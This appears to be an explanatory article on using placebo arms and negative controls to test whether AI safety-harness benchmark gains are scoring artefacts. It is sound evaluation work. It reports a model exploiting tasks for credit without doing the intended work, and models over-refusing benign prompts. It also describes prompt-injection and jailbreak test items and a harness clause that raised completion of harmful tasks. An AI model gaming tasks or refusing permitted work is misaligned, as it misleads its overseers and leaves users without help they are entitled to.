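# Placebo arms and negative controls for testing whether a benchmark gain is a scoring artefact

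## What placebo arms and negative controls test

Placebo arms and negative controls are comparison conditions that experimenters use to test whether a measured improvement comes from the intervention being studied or from something that accompanied it. Both have long been used in medicine and laboratory science. Researchers who evaluate AI systems have started to use them too, because a benchmark score can rise for reasons unrelated to better behaviour.

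Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Its engineers add two pages of rules about doses and drug interactions to the start of every conversation, along with an instruction to open each reply with "I have checked this answer for safety." They then run 100 test questions with and without the new text, and a second language model marks each reply safe or unsafe. It marks 60 replies safe without the text and 78 with it.

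The 18-point gain could have any of three explanations, and the score alone can't distinguish between them. The rules may work, as the engineers would like to conclude. The marking model may tend to pass any reply that opens with a reassurance, in which case the chatbot gets better marks for the same advice. Or any two pages of sober instructions, even about punctuation, might have made the chatbot more careful.

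### Harness, grader, lift and artefact

The engineers' text is a small safety harness, meaning the prompts, filters, rules and control code that developers put around a model to make it behave more safely without retraining it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines "harness" more widely, to include tools, memory, retries and anything else that lets a model carry out a task. *How good is your harness?*, which analyses scores on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, found that picking the best harness raised scores about as much as picking the best model.

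*Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses "harness" for the program that runs a benchmark, including its answer parsers and metrics. Here that program is always "evaluation software", and "harness" means only what surrounds the model.

A grader is whatever turns a reply into a score. It can be a language model with a rubric, a text-matching rule, a unit test (a small program that checks whether code does its job) or a person. Lift is the score with the harness minus the score without it, on the same items, so the chatbot's lift is 18 points. A scoring artefact is a change in score that comes from how the evaluation parses or grades replies, with no matching change in the quality the benchmark is supposed to measure. An artefact can appear without anyone cheating, since the engineers may have added the opening sentence to help users and never thought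 about the grader.

### Where the methods come from

A patient who expects a pill to help may feel better for that reason alone, so researchers in drug trials give some patients a placebo, an inert pill, and credit the drug only with improvement beyond the placebo group's. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to software. They gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI system was adjusting the difficulty to suit them. In the first experiment, with 369 participants, this claim raised people's expectations of their own performance. In the second, with 100, it raised their ratings of how well they had done. Neither experiment found a significant difference in error rates.

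The same pattern can appear in benchmarks, where a score based on an impression can change while what it is meant to measure stays the same. The analogy with medicine is imperfect because an inert pill works through the patient's expectation, whereas a benchmark has both a model, in the patient's place, and a grader, and a placebo can raise the score by affecting either.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) traces negative controls to laboratory experiments, where researchers often include a condition that leaves out or neutralises the key ingredient, or measure an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. If an effect still appears, something else produced it. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen brought the term into wide use in epidemiology in 2010. Suppose that old people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter and also break fewer bones.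 The vaccine does not protect bones, so the vaccinated group was probably healthier to begin with, which casts doubt on how much the vaccine reduced deaths.

In this framework, a valid negative control must have no causal link with the treatment (or, where the control replaces the treatment, with the outcome), and it must be exposed to the same bias as the main comparison. People forget the shared bias more easily, but Bots and colleagues rule out any variable that lacks it. When the concern is faulty measurement, the control must share the source of the measurement error.

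In a benchmark, the source of bias is usually the grader. A negative-control prompt is a test item on which the harness should not affect the quality of the answer, so a change in score points to a fault in the measurement or an unintended effect of the harness. The chatbot's engineers could use questions about household electricity. The harness's rules about drug doses are irrelevant to wiring, but with the harness on, the replies still open with the same reassuring sentence and go to the same grader under the same rubric. The harness should not affect answers to arithmetic problems either, but if these were graded by text matching, they could not reveal a bias towards reassurance, because text matching does not reward it.

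A placebo arm applies the laboratory idea to the treatment instead of the outcome. This test condition keeps the harness's incidental features, such as length and format, but removes the ingredient that is supposed to work. For the chatbot, it could be two pages of rules about punctuation and date formats, with the same layout and the same instruction about the opening sentence.

One placebo can hold only some features constant, so researchers sometimes run several. Here, a "placebo panel" means several placebo arms run side by side, each keeping a different set of incidental features. The chatbot's panel might have one arm with the punctuation rules and the opening sentence, a second with only the rules, and a third with only the sentence. The term "placebo panel" has no settled definition, and *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* cites earlier work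 saying that the older term "placebo test", from political science and economics, has none either.

### Three subtractions

Write S for the score in a given condition. Three differences matter:

- lift = S(harness) − S(none)
- placebo lift = S(placebo) − S(none)
- content effect = S(harness) − S(placebo)

The lift is the sum of the placebo lift and the content effect. In Kosch and colleagues' terms, a "placebo study" measures the placebo lift by comparing a sham with a plain baseline, while a "placebo-controlled study" measures the content effect by comparing the working system with the sham. Showing that the rules themselves have an effect requires a placebo-controlled study.

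*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested a small language model trained only on French, on roughly the amount of text a child meets. Putting a block of French–English vocabulary statements before English test questions seemed to raise scores by 5 to 9 points on three language-understanding tasks, which would suggest that the model could use a dictionary to carry its knowledge across languages. The paper then reran the test with two other blocks, one of unrelated vocabulary statements as a placebo and one of tautologies. The real dictionary gained 2.33 points over no block, the placebo 2.60 and the tautologies 1.60. The content effect, which is the real dictionary's gain minus the placebo's, was therefore −0.27 points.

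Most of the original 5 to 9 point gain came from a change in the answer template. The first comparison used an English template without the block and a French one with it. When every arm used the same template, the gain fell to about 2 points, and this remainder did not depend on the dictionary's content.

A content effect near zero can also mislead if the placebo contains some of the active ingredient. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) raises this objection in a dispute over whether scientists who adopt language models publish more. Critics had assigned sham "adoption" to authors by keyword or at random. Prolific authors were more likely both to receive a sham flag and to be real adopters, so real adopters appeared in the placebo group about 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as they should have. Such a placebo overstates the artefact and hides part of any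 true effect.

### Was it the model or the grader?

Placebo lift can come from a scoring artefact, a non-specific effect, or both. A non-specific effect is a real change in the model's behaviour that any similar added text would cause. For example, if two pages about punctuation make the chatbot less likely to recommend a dose, its users are safer, even though the rules about doses did not cause the change.

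A little algebra makes the problem precise. Let Q be the share of replies that really are safe, and let E be the grader's net error, defined as S − Q. Then

placebo lift = [Q(placebo) − Q(none)] + [E(placebo) − E(none)]

where the first bracket is the non-specific effect and the second is the artefact. The scores alone give only the total. The same split applies to the content effect:

content effect = [Q(harness) − Q(placebo)] + [E(harness) − E(placebo)]

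The error terms cancel here only if the grader errs equally on both arms, so the chatbot's placebo keeps the opening sentence. Without it, any points the grader awards for the sentence itself would be counted in the content effect and wrongly credited to the rules.

One way to separate the brackets is to keep the advice fixed and change only the text around it. The engineers take the replies that the chatbot gave without any harness, add the opening sentence to each, and send them back to the grader. The advice is the same, so Q is unchanged and any change in score is a change in E. They can also remove the sentence from the harness replies and regrade those. Running both tests is useful because a reassuring sentence may affect the score of a bad reply but not that of a good one. The method assumes that the added text has no value of its own, which is true of an empty assurance but not of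 a real warning such as "do not exceed four tablets a day".

The other way is to score the same responses with a second, independent grader. If the placebo's gain persists when pharmacists grade the replies, the chatbot's behaviour probably changed, but if the gain vanishes, the first grader probably produced it. The graders' independence matters more than their number, because two language models that both overrate long, well-organised answers will agree with each other and both be wrong. OpenAI's playbook gives an example of re-examination changing a result. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successful runs had used shortcuts that earned credit without doing the intended work, and disqualifying those runs lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. In that case the model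 had exploited the tasks, which is a different fault from a grader overrating prefaces, but re-examining fixed outputs catches both.

### The example with numbers

The engineers run the placebo arm, and 70 of its 100 replies pass. They also regrade the bare replies with the opening sentence pasted on, and run 100 electricity questions with and without the harness. The intervals below treat the arms as independent samples, except in the regrading row.

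| Comparison | Safe replies out of 100 | Difference | 95% interval | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness against none | 78 and 60 | +18 | about 5 to 31 | lift |
| Placebo against none | 70 and 60 | +10 | about −3 to 23 | placebo lift |
| Harness against placebo | 78 and 70 | +8 | about −4 to 20 | content effect |
| Bare replies with and without the pasted sentence | 67 and 60 | +7 | about 2 to 12, if all seven changes go the same way | scoring artefact |
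| Electricity questions with and without the harness | 81 and 80 | +1 | about −10 to 12 | artefact or unintended effect |

The point estimates attribute 7 of the 18 points to the grader, 3 to a non-specific effect and 8 to the rules, but the last two are too uncertain for this breakdown to be published. The total lift is clearly above zero, and so is the grader artefact if its seven changes all go in the same direction. The effect of the rules, which is the one the engineers care about, is compatible with both zero and 20 points. The non-specific effect is the difference between two noisy numbers, and its interval runs from about −10 to 16 points.

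More questions would help, but each arm would need about 470. That number comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions, (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.08², where 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The benchmark's 100 questions were enough to detect the lift but far too few to show how much of it came from the content. This will be common, since the content effect is smaller than the lift whenever the placebo also raises the score.

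The +1 result on the electricity questions is only weak evidence against a scoring artefact. Its interval reaches 12, so it does not exclude a 10-point artefact, which would be large enough to account for the whole placebo lift. *Negative controls*, an article on the method's caveats, warns that an average near zero can also hide two faults that shift scores in opposite directions. For example, a grader that rewards the opening sentence and penalises length could produce this result.

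### Masking, positive controls and ceilings

Masked grading means that the grader cannot tell which condition produced a reply, just as doctors in a masked drug trial don't know who got the inert pill. Removing the label "harness" from a file is easy, but the replies themselves can also reveal the condition. A sentence at the top of every harness reply identifies the arm as surely as a label would. The engineers can strip that sentence before grading or add it to the replies from every arm. Either step also removes the sentence's direct influence on the score, so masking partly serves the purpose of regrading. Differences in how the replies are written are harder to remove. If the rules lead the chatbot to write in numbered steps, for example, rewriting the steps as ordinary prose may damage the advice.

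A null result on a control is informative only if the evaluation could have detected an effect. Testing this requires a positive control, which is a known difference or planted fault that a sound evaluation must detect. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a chapter in a handbook for research with health records, treats both negative and positive controls as questions whose answer the researcher already knows. The chatbot's engineers could have a pharmacist write ten dangerous replies, swap them in for ten safe ones, and check that the score falls by about ten points. If it falls by only three, the grader is missing most of the dangerous replies, and its scores for the harness are weak evidence too.

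Epidemiologists can use many negative controls instead of one. Bots and colleagues describe an approach by Schuemie and colleagues that used 37 in one application and 67 in another. When the true effect is zero for every control, the estimates show how far off the method tends to be, and a researcher can widen the interval on the main result to match. A benchmark team could do something similar with many small sets of questions on unrelated subjects.

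A score cannot go above 100%, so an arm that starts near the top has little room to show an improvement or an artefact. This ceiling effect makes harmless chit-chat a poor negative control for a safety grader, because nearly every reply already passes. The electricity questions have a milder form of the problem, since only 20 replies fail without the harness. On the medical questions, the pasted sentence turned 7 of 40 failing replies into passes. At the same rate, it would turn three or four of the failing electricity replies into passes. The engineers should therefore have expected an artefact of around 3.5 points there, which is far too small to detect with 100 questions per arm.

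### Paired items and equivalence margins

The arms in the example use the same 100 questions, so an analysis that treats them as independent ignores the pairing. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the questions on which two arms disagree. If b is the number of questions that pass only with the harness and c is the number that pass only with the placebo, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). When b + c is small, the exact version of the test calculates the probability that fair coin flips would give a split at least this uneven.

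The strength of the evidence for the 8-point content effect depends on those counts. If 8 questions improve and none gets worse, the exact p-value is about 0.008 and the interval narrows to roughly 3 to 13 points. If 20 improve and 12 get worse, the net gain is still 8, but the p-value is about 0.2. Both cases can produce the same scores, 78 and 70, so readers need the counts to tell them apart.

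The 12 can't be read as the number of questions on which the harness does harm because, as *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) explains, language models give different answers on different runs. If both arms have a 50% chance of success on every item and run independently, a quarter of the items will pass without the harness and fail with it even though the harness has no effect. If each arm instead runs three times per item and the averages are compared, about 34% of items will still look worse with the harness by chance. Counts of gains and losses describe what happened in those runs, and showing that the harness harms particular items requires many more runs of each.

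Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two conditions are equal either. To argue that they are, a researcher has to fix an equivalence margin in advance, a difference too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval for the difference (by convention the 90% interval) lies inside it. Bots and colleagues likewise advise deciding what will count as a null result before looking at the results of a negative control. With a margin of 5 points either way, neither the content effect nor the electricity result in the example meets this standard. If the electricity score truly does not move, it would take about 1,100 questions per arm to have an 80% chance of confirming that any change is within that margin.

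*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small code-writing models that try to repair their own errors, shows how little a placebo comparison can settle with few items. With the learned repair advice in the prompt, 10 of 40 problems passed a first screen, against 12 with the placebo. With the advice trained into the model's weights, 8 passed, against 10 with the placebo. The placebo was ahead both times, but the two arms disagreed on only 6 to 8 problems in each comparison. With so few, an exact McNemar test reaches the 5% level only if every disagreement favours the same arm. The paper does not claim that the advice and the placebo are equivalent, and these results could not have supported that claim.

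### What evaluations leave unstated

Zhang critically reviews how researchers evaluate tools and skills, where a skill is a reusable written procedure that an AI agent can load when a task calls for it. Zhang examined 35 study designs in detail, and the review's evidence table lists the number of runs as "not specified" for 13 of them. That label covers only the passages Zhang cites, so some of those papers may state the number elsewhere. None of the reviewed studies reports the share of tasks on which a skill lowers the expected result. Zhang chose the studies to illustrate problems of method, so neither figure is a rate for the field.

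The review borrows a remedy from drug regulation. Under an addendum to the international guideline on clinical trials, researchers should state five things about any effect they estimate: the population, the treatment, the outcome, the handling of events that interrupt treatment, and the summary measure. For a safety harness, the equivalents are the set of test items, the exact text each arm receives, the grader and its rubric, the handling of refusals and time-outs, and the averaging method. The handling of interruptions is a likely source of artefacts. Suppose a harness has a filter that blocks some replies, and the evaluation software drops blocked items from the count. The harness arm is then scored on a different and probably easier set of questions, so part of its gain comes from the change in questions.

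Extra computation is also an incidental feature, and a placebo of equal length does not always use the same amount of it. Zhang describes a study by Hajimiri and colleagues of web agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on websites. Three add-on systems for memory and skills had appeared to help these agents. When the researchers gave an agent without add-ons 15 steps instead of 10 and trimmed the page text it had to read, it matched or beat all three systems overall.

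Zhang also proposes something close to a placebo arm for skills, in which the agent sees the names and descriptions of the available skills but cannot open them. This would test whether the list alone changes the agent's behaviour. It may have done so in a study by Tank and Nama, where an agent passed some tasks with no skills on offer but failed them when a skill library was present, although it had not opened any skills. The second run may also just have gone differently. Tank and Nama could not distinguish these explanations because they ran each condition once per task and had no arm with only the list. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) argues that a placebo of equal length should be a default control for prompt skills. Few safety harnesses have had any placebo arm.

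## Two safety harnesses tested without a placebo arm

In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) evaluated a safety harness they had built at Intel for companies that use off-the-shelf models and can't retrain them. In *The Harness Is the Contract*, Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026) evaluated one they had built for government regulators in South Australia. Both papers report gains, but neither compares its harness with a placebo. Each team also chose its own tests and graders, so readers have to rely heavily on the team's checks of its own results, and Khan and colleagues ran many of these.

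### How Enmo Safety works

When a user sends a prompt, Enmo Safety does four things:

1. A set of text-matching rules scans the prompt and any attached document for signs of harm and produces a risk score from 0 to 4.
2. If a rule fires, the harness adds a piece of guidance on that kind of harm to its standing safety prompt.
3. The harness marks attached documents as untrusted material that the model should read but not obey. The paper calls this "spotlighting".
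4. If the risk score is high and the model still replies with practical instructions, an output guard replaces the reply with a short refusal and a safe alternative.

The harness is about 200 lines of Python and calls no second model while it runs. Between versions, a separate model reads a sample of failures and proposes one change to the rules or the prompt. The change is kept only if unsafe replies do not rise, refusals of benign prompts (harmless requests that a model should answer) do not rise beyond a small allowance, and at least one of the two falls.

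The team compared four conditions: the bare model, a hand-written "seed" harness, the version that evolved from it, and a condition that only marked untrusted text. The test items came from six public benchmarks. HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests, and JailbreakBench contains harmful requests that the team phrased to get around refusals. AgentHarm has equal numbers of harmful and benign tasks for models that use tools. A set from the company deepset has documents that the model should summarise without following the instructions planted in them. XSTest has benign prompts that look dangerous. A language model other than the one under test graded most replies.

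The first evolved version appeared to make one model, GPT-5.3-Codex, less safe. The share of attack items with an unsafe outcome was 8.0% without a harness, 9.7% with the seed and 13.3% with the evolved version. The change was not statistically significant, but it appeared on every benchmark of harmful requests. Khan and colleagues concluded that clauses written to reduce needless refusals had acted as permissions, so they rewrote the harness and tried again.

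### Six models and two significant results

The largest run tested six models on 300 new items, 225 of them attacks, once per condition. The table shows the percentage of attack items with an unsafe outcome, starting with the model that did worst without the harness.

| Model | No harness | Full harness | Reported p, none against full | Marking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9 | 7.1 | 0.035 | 11.6 |
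| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 3.6 | 0.036 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 0.238 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.000 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.210 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.648 | 2.7 |

Unsafe outcomes fell significantly for two models, from 29 to 16 for MAI Code and from 23 to 8 for Gemma. The other four models did not change significantly, and GLM's rate rose slightly.

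If the harness had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the six models would still reach p < 0.05 about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises both 0.035 and 0.036 to about 0.21. Khan and colleagues count eighteen uncorrected paired tests, and correcting for all eighteen raises both values above 0.6. Two or more p-values below 0.05 are less likely than one to occur by chance, though. Under the same assumptions, this would happen about 3% of the time in six tests and about 23% of the time in eighteen.

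Gemma's p-value also seems to be for a different outcome from the unsafe rate reported beside it. However the items overlap, a fall from 23 unsafe outcomes to 8 gives an exact McNemar p-value of at most 0.011, well below the reported 0.036. The test probably pools attacks with benign prompts and counts a refused benign prompt as a failure. This is consistent with an earlier run on GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the harness fixed 10 items and broke 3. The net gain of 7 matches one fewer unsafe outcome plus six fewer refusals of benign prompts. If the same pooling explains Gemma's figure, the evidence that the harness made Gemma safer on attacks is stronger than it looks, with a p-value of at most about 0.064 after correction for six tests.

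Even if both improvements are real, the run doesn't show what caused them. Marking untrusted text accounts for only 1.3 of the 5.8 points on MAI Code and 0.4 of the 6.6 points on Gemma. The rest must come from the safety prompt, the triggered guidance or the output guard, or from chance, since each model ran only once per condition.

### What the team's own checks found

In the first two rounds of testing, the harness seemed to help GPT-5.3-Codex resist planted instructions. The share that the grader marked as obeyed fell from 24.0% to 16.0% in the first round and from 18.0% to 10.0% in the second. The team then read the second round's failures and found that most were one-sentence summaries that mentioned the planted question, which the grader had counted as obeying it.

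With a corrected rubric and new items, GPT-5.3-Codex followed no planted instructions in any condition. Khan and colleagues now attribute the earlier gap largely to the grader. An apparent 8-point benefit had therefore shown up twice, though the model may rarely have followed planted instructions in the first place. Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed a benefit after the correction, as the rate at which it followed planted instructions fell from 10.0% to 0.0% on the new items.

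The misjudged summaries the paper describes came from the harness and marking-alone arms. Researchers who look for grading errors mainly among a treatment's failures tend to find errors that count against it. The team limited this bias by applying the new rubric to every condition in the next run. Grading a few dozen handwritten summaries, some obeying the planted instruction and some only mentioning it, could have exposed the fault before the first run.

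A second grader, a text-matching refusal detector, also had problems. It labelled clear refusals and, until the correction, every benign prompt without help from the language model. The team checked its agreement with the language-model grader using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.22 in the first round and 0.05 in the second, when the two agreed on only 30.6% of replies. The detector read only the opening of each reply and missed refusals that redirected the user elsewhere. A harness that changes how replies open could therefore change the refusal count without changing how many users get help.

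Khan and colleagues also compared attack items on which the rules fired with items the rules missed. Unsafe rates were similar (p from 0.30 to 1.0 across twelve comparisons), and they infer that the harness works through its prompt and its marking of untrusted text, with little help from the rules. The inference is plausible, but the test is weak. Gemma had only 8 unsafe outcomes left across the two groups. The rules may also fire on harder items, in which case equal rates could hide a real benefit. A better test would compare how far the harness lowered the bare model's unsafe rate in each group.

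### A placebo panel for Enmo Safety

None of the conditions gave a model inert text. Marking alone is an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, but it removes the safety rules and the text that carries them together. The seed harness added about 1,500 characters to the system message, and the first evolved version added about 2,000. The ablation can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of adding a page of serious instructions.

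In the second round, the text seemed to add nothing. Marking alone matched or beat every version of the full harness on the overall unsafe rate. It scored 0.0% on Haiku, the same as the best version, and 2.7% on GPT-5.3-Codex, where the best version scored 5.4%. A third-round experiment suggested that the text did help. When a redesign used a two-sentence prompt for requests that triggered no rule, GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe replies on the development items rose from 2 to 8. Khan and colleagues took this as evidence that the full safety prompt protects against harms the rules miss. It may, but the short prompt cut both length and content, and the loss of either could explain the rise.

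The closest thing to a placebo comparison is a test of two wordings of the same clause. When no rule fires, the harness adds a clause that tells the model no harm was detected and asks it to complete the task. On harmful tool tasks altered to get past the rules, this clause raised the completion rate from 12% without a harness to 28% for MAI Code, and from 0% to 16% for Haiku 5.5. A reworded clause that gave no assurance about the request brought the rates down to 8% and 0%. Both versions add text, so the models are probably responding to what the clause says. The comparison is small, though, with each task accounting for 4 percentage points.

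A placebo panel could test the rest. Every arm would keep the marking of untrusted text, because the marking-alone condition already measures its effect. Every arm would also switch off the output guard, which overwrites replies and would hide what the model wrote. The harness text, with these same settings, would then face four comparisons:

| Comparison arm | What the model receives | What the comparison tests |
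|---|---|---|
| Marking alone | No safety text | Whether the text has any effect |
| Neutral rules | Rules about dates, spelling and layout, with the same length, headings and commanding tone | Whether safety content matters beyond length and tone |
| General caution | Reminders to be careful, of the same length, with no categories of harm and no procedures | Whether the specific rules add anything to a reminder |
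| Shuffled guidance | The real safety prompt, with the triggered guidance moved to other prompts at random | Whether matching guidance to the prompt matters |

The neutral rules are a length-matched placebo like the one in the coding-skill study discussed next. Their length has to match for each prompt, because triggered guidance makes the harness text longer for some prompts than for others. The shuffling should be done separately for attacks and benign prompts. The rules flag 38.7% of attacks but only 5.3% of benign prompts, so shuffling across the two groups would attach many more warnings to benign prompts and could raise refusals for that reason alone.

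The general-caution arm is not inert, since a reminder to be careful may make a model safer. If it did as well as the real harness, users would still benefit from the text, but writing and evolving detailed rules would have added little.

This panel would need more items than the six-model run had. Suppose the neutral rules lowered Gemma's rate from 9.8% with marking alone to 6.7%, halfway to 3.6%. The remaining content effect would be 3.1 points. By the standard formula for two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 790 attack items per arm, or fewer if every arm used the same items. People should also grade a sample of the replies, which nobody did for the original study.

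### What benign prompts can detect

A harness that refuses every request gets a perfect score on harmful prompts. Benign prompts reveal this over-refusal, because a good harness should not stop the model from answering them. In that sense they are negative controls. More refusals of benign prompts mean that users get less help, which is a real side effect, but they don't show that the grader misjudged the attack items.

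In Enmo's first two rounds, the benign prompts could not have exposed the fault with planted instructions, because the refusal detector labelled the benign prompts while the language model decided whether planted instructions had been obeyed. A negative control must be subject to the same bias as the result it checks, and the benign prompts were not.

In the second round, the full harness lowered Haiku 4.5's unsafe rate from 3.1% to 0.0%, but its refusals of benign tool tasks rose from 42.3% to 61.5%. The unreliable detector produced the refusal figures, so the size of the increase is doubtful. With the corrected grading and new items, Haiku refused 28.0% of benign prompts both with and without the harness, and its unsafe rate fell from 2.8% to 0.5%. With the harness, GPT-5.3-Codex's refusals of benign prompts fell from 13.3% to 5.3%, and its unsafe rate fell only slightly, from 2.3% to 1.9%.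 A general increase in refusals cannot explain either pattern, but neither model's overall change was statistically significant.

The choice of benign prompts also matters. In the first round, Haiku refused none of the XSTest prompts in any condition, but without a harness it refused 77.8% of the benign AgentHarm tasks. Many of the replies counted as refusals said that the model could not run the tools, which the test described in text but did not connect. The evolution procedure then added an instruction, beginning "For benchmark tool-use tasks", to treat the tools as available. With this instruction and one other clause, refusals fell from 88.9% under the seed harness to 72.2%. Some of that improvement would probably disappear in a product whose tools work.

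In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) checked for over-refusal across models instead of across harnesses. They audited four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. AgentHarm gives safety credit whenever a model does not complete a harmful task, whether it refused or tried and failed. If blanket refusal explained the best AgentHarm scores, the models with those scores should also refuse more of XSTest's safe prompts. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and over-refusal, adjusted for a measure of general knowledge, was −0.01.

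This is only weak evidence against blanket refusal as the explanation. Wang and colleagues estimate that a panel of 18 models can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, and they describe the results of their full planned check as mixed. All but two of the models refused 15% of the safe prompts or fewer, so there was little variation in refusal rates to correlate with other measures. Haiku's results in the Enmo study raise a further doubt, because they show that a model can answer every XSTest prompt and still refuse most benign tool tasks.

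The audit also shows how a common score can reward excessive caution. R-Judge, another of the four benchmarks, asks a model to label recorded agent sessions as safe or unsafe. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches). If a share π of the sessions is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

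F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

On R-Judge, π is 0.527, and this policy scores 0.690 without reading anything. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe sessions to some extent.

### A response format that changes how refusals are counted

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also score refusals with F1. Their benchmark has 146 questions on subjects such as court procedure, housing and mental health, and a model should refuse 16 of them. A model that refused every question would score about 0.198 by the same formula. Without the harness, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.2025, and the evaluation software recorded it as refusing 97.3% of the questions.

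The South Australian harness has three layers. The first adds policy instructions suited to the question, such as a ban on personalised legal advice. The second restricts the model's evidence to a register of 951 government sources. The third makes the model end its answer with a block of eight labelled fields, one of which records whether it is refusing. The team ran ten models in four conditions: the question alone, two kinds of document retrieval without the harness, and the full harness.

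All ten models had a higher refusal-F1 with the harness than with the question alone. The gains ranged from 0.02 on Phi-4 to 0.65 on GPT-5.5, and Opus's score rose to 0.80. Opus's recorded refusal rate on low-risk questions, none of which called for a refusal, fell from 92.9% to zero.

These numbers depend on how the evaluation software recognises a refusal. If a reply contains a yes-or-no refusal field, the software uses that field. Otherwise it searches for ten phrases, including "I can't", "won't" and "refuse". With the question alone, the models had no such field, so the software relied on the phrases. With the harness, every model complied with the format more than 98% of the time, so the software almost always used the field. Adding the harness therefore also changed how refusals were measured.

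The fixed format could raise the score in two ways. First, it could remove false positives. A bare reply that explains what to do if a landlord refuses to make repairs might count as a refusal because of a single word. The paper gives a similar case, in which a reply says it cannot find the information in a passage and then answers anyway. A "no" in the refusal field corrects such errors. Second, the format could catch refusals that would otherwise be missed. A bare reply that sends the user to a crisis line without using any of the ten phrases counts as an answer, but with a "yes" in the field it counts as a correct refusal. Either change raises F1 even if the user reads the same advice.

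Some of Opus's 142 recorded refusals without the harness may have been cautious answers. By the paper's classification, only 14.8% of them had no citation, no referral to a service and no helpful context. The rest could include real refusals that pointed the user elsewhere, which the counts don't distinguish from cautious answers.

The harness also used some of the benchmark's answer labels. It added instructions to the prompt when a question was labelled as high-risk, for escalation to a person, or for refusal. For questions labelled for refusal, the compact version of the prompt included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests and set the refusal field to "yes". Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclose this and describe the added text as help with the format, arguing that the model still had to judge the question. But the model received the refusal instruction only on questions where refusing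 was correct.

They then recalculated their results on the 103 questions that had no such cue. On the full benchmark, the average overlap between the sets of questions that any two models refused was 0.186 without the harness and 0.326 with it. On the 103 questions, the overlap was slightly lower with the harness (0.105) than without it (0.127). They could not repeat the F1 comparison because every question that called for a refusal had a cue. The fall in needless refusals on low-risk questions remains, because none of those questions had a cue, but the change in how the software counts refusals could still explain it.

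The two retrieval conditions offer a rough check on the format, because they also included a refusal field but not the harness's policy instructions. The gap between the most and least refusing models shrank from 95.9 points with the question alone to 37.7 and 34.9 points with retrieval, and to 21.9 with the harness, so about four-fifths of the narrowing occurred without the policy instructions. The retrieved documents could have caused this as easily as the format, since a model given a relevant source has less reason to decline. The paper doesn't report F1 scores for these conditions, which would have been more useful to compare.

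Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose counting refusals again in every condition, using only the phrase list. That would treat the conditions alike but apply the list's mistakes to all of them. A more informative test would give the bare models the same refusal field and nothing else from the harness. This would require 1,460 extra replies, one for each pairing of model and question. People could then read the replies from both arms with the refusal field removed and decide whether the model had actually refused to help.

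## A coding skill compared with a placebo of equal length

Mehmet İşcan of Yıldız Technical University in Istanbul ran a placebo arm for a coding skill, which neither safety team did for its own work. The skill in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a theory is corroborated when it survives serious attempts to refute it. It is a set of instructions for a language model to treat each program as a conjecture, design severe tests that the program would fail if it were wrong, score the severity of each test, and revise before answering. Developers usually judge such skills by asking a second language model to rate the output. İşcan wanted to know whether the code itself improved and, if so, whether Popper's ideas were the reason.

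The study was preregistered, meaning that İşcan published the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data they applied to.

### Four arms and three contrasts

The main experiment had four arms:

- **No skill.** The model receives only the programming problem.
- **Headings only.** The model also receives the skill's section headings, which use Popper's terms, and an "output contract", which sets out the form of the answer. There is no procedure under the headings.
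- **Full skill.** The model receives the same headings and contract, with the whole procedure underneath.
- **Placebo.** The model receives general advice on good programming, matched in length to the full skill, with nothing from Popper.

The headings-only score minus the no-skill score estimates the effect of a bare scaffold. The full-skill score minus the headings-only score estimates what the procedure adds to that scaffold. The full-skill score minus the placebo score is the effect of the skill's content, with length and a general tone of good practice held roughly constant.

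İşcan warns against treating the difference between the full skill and the headings arm as the effect of Popper's vocabulary. The full skill also adds a numbered procedure, a severity formula, a passage on risky predictions and rules for revising, and it is much longer. The headings arm already contains much of the vocabulary, so subtracting it removes part of the effect that a vocabulary test should measure. A proper test would keep the procedure and rewrite it in ordinary words.

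The placebo's ordinary programming advice may itself improve code, so a tie with the placebo would mean that Popper's advice is no better than ordinary advice, though both might still help. İşcan had also not yet compiled the counts of tokens (the word fragments that models read) that would show how closely the lengths match.

The full skill runs to about 4,874 tokens, and one of the available ways of running the small model silently cut prompts off at 2,048. İşcan ran the model another way, a precaution worth copying. With the cutoff, most of the skill would have been missing from the full-skill arm, and the result could have looked like evidence that the skill does nothing.

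### The large model had no room to improve

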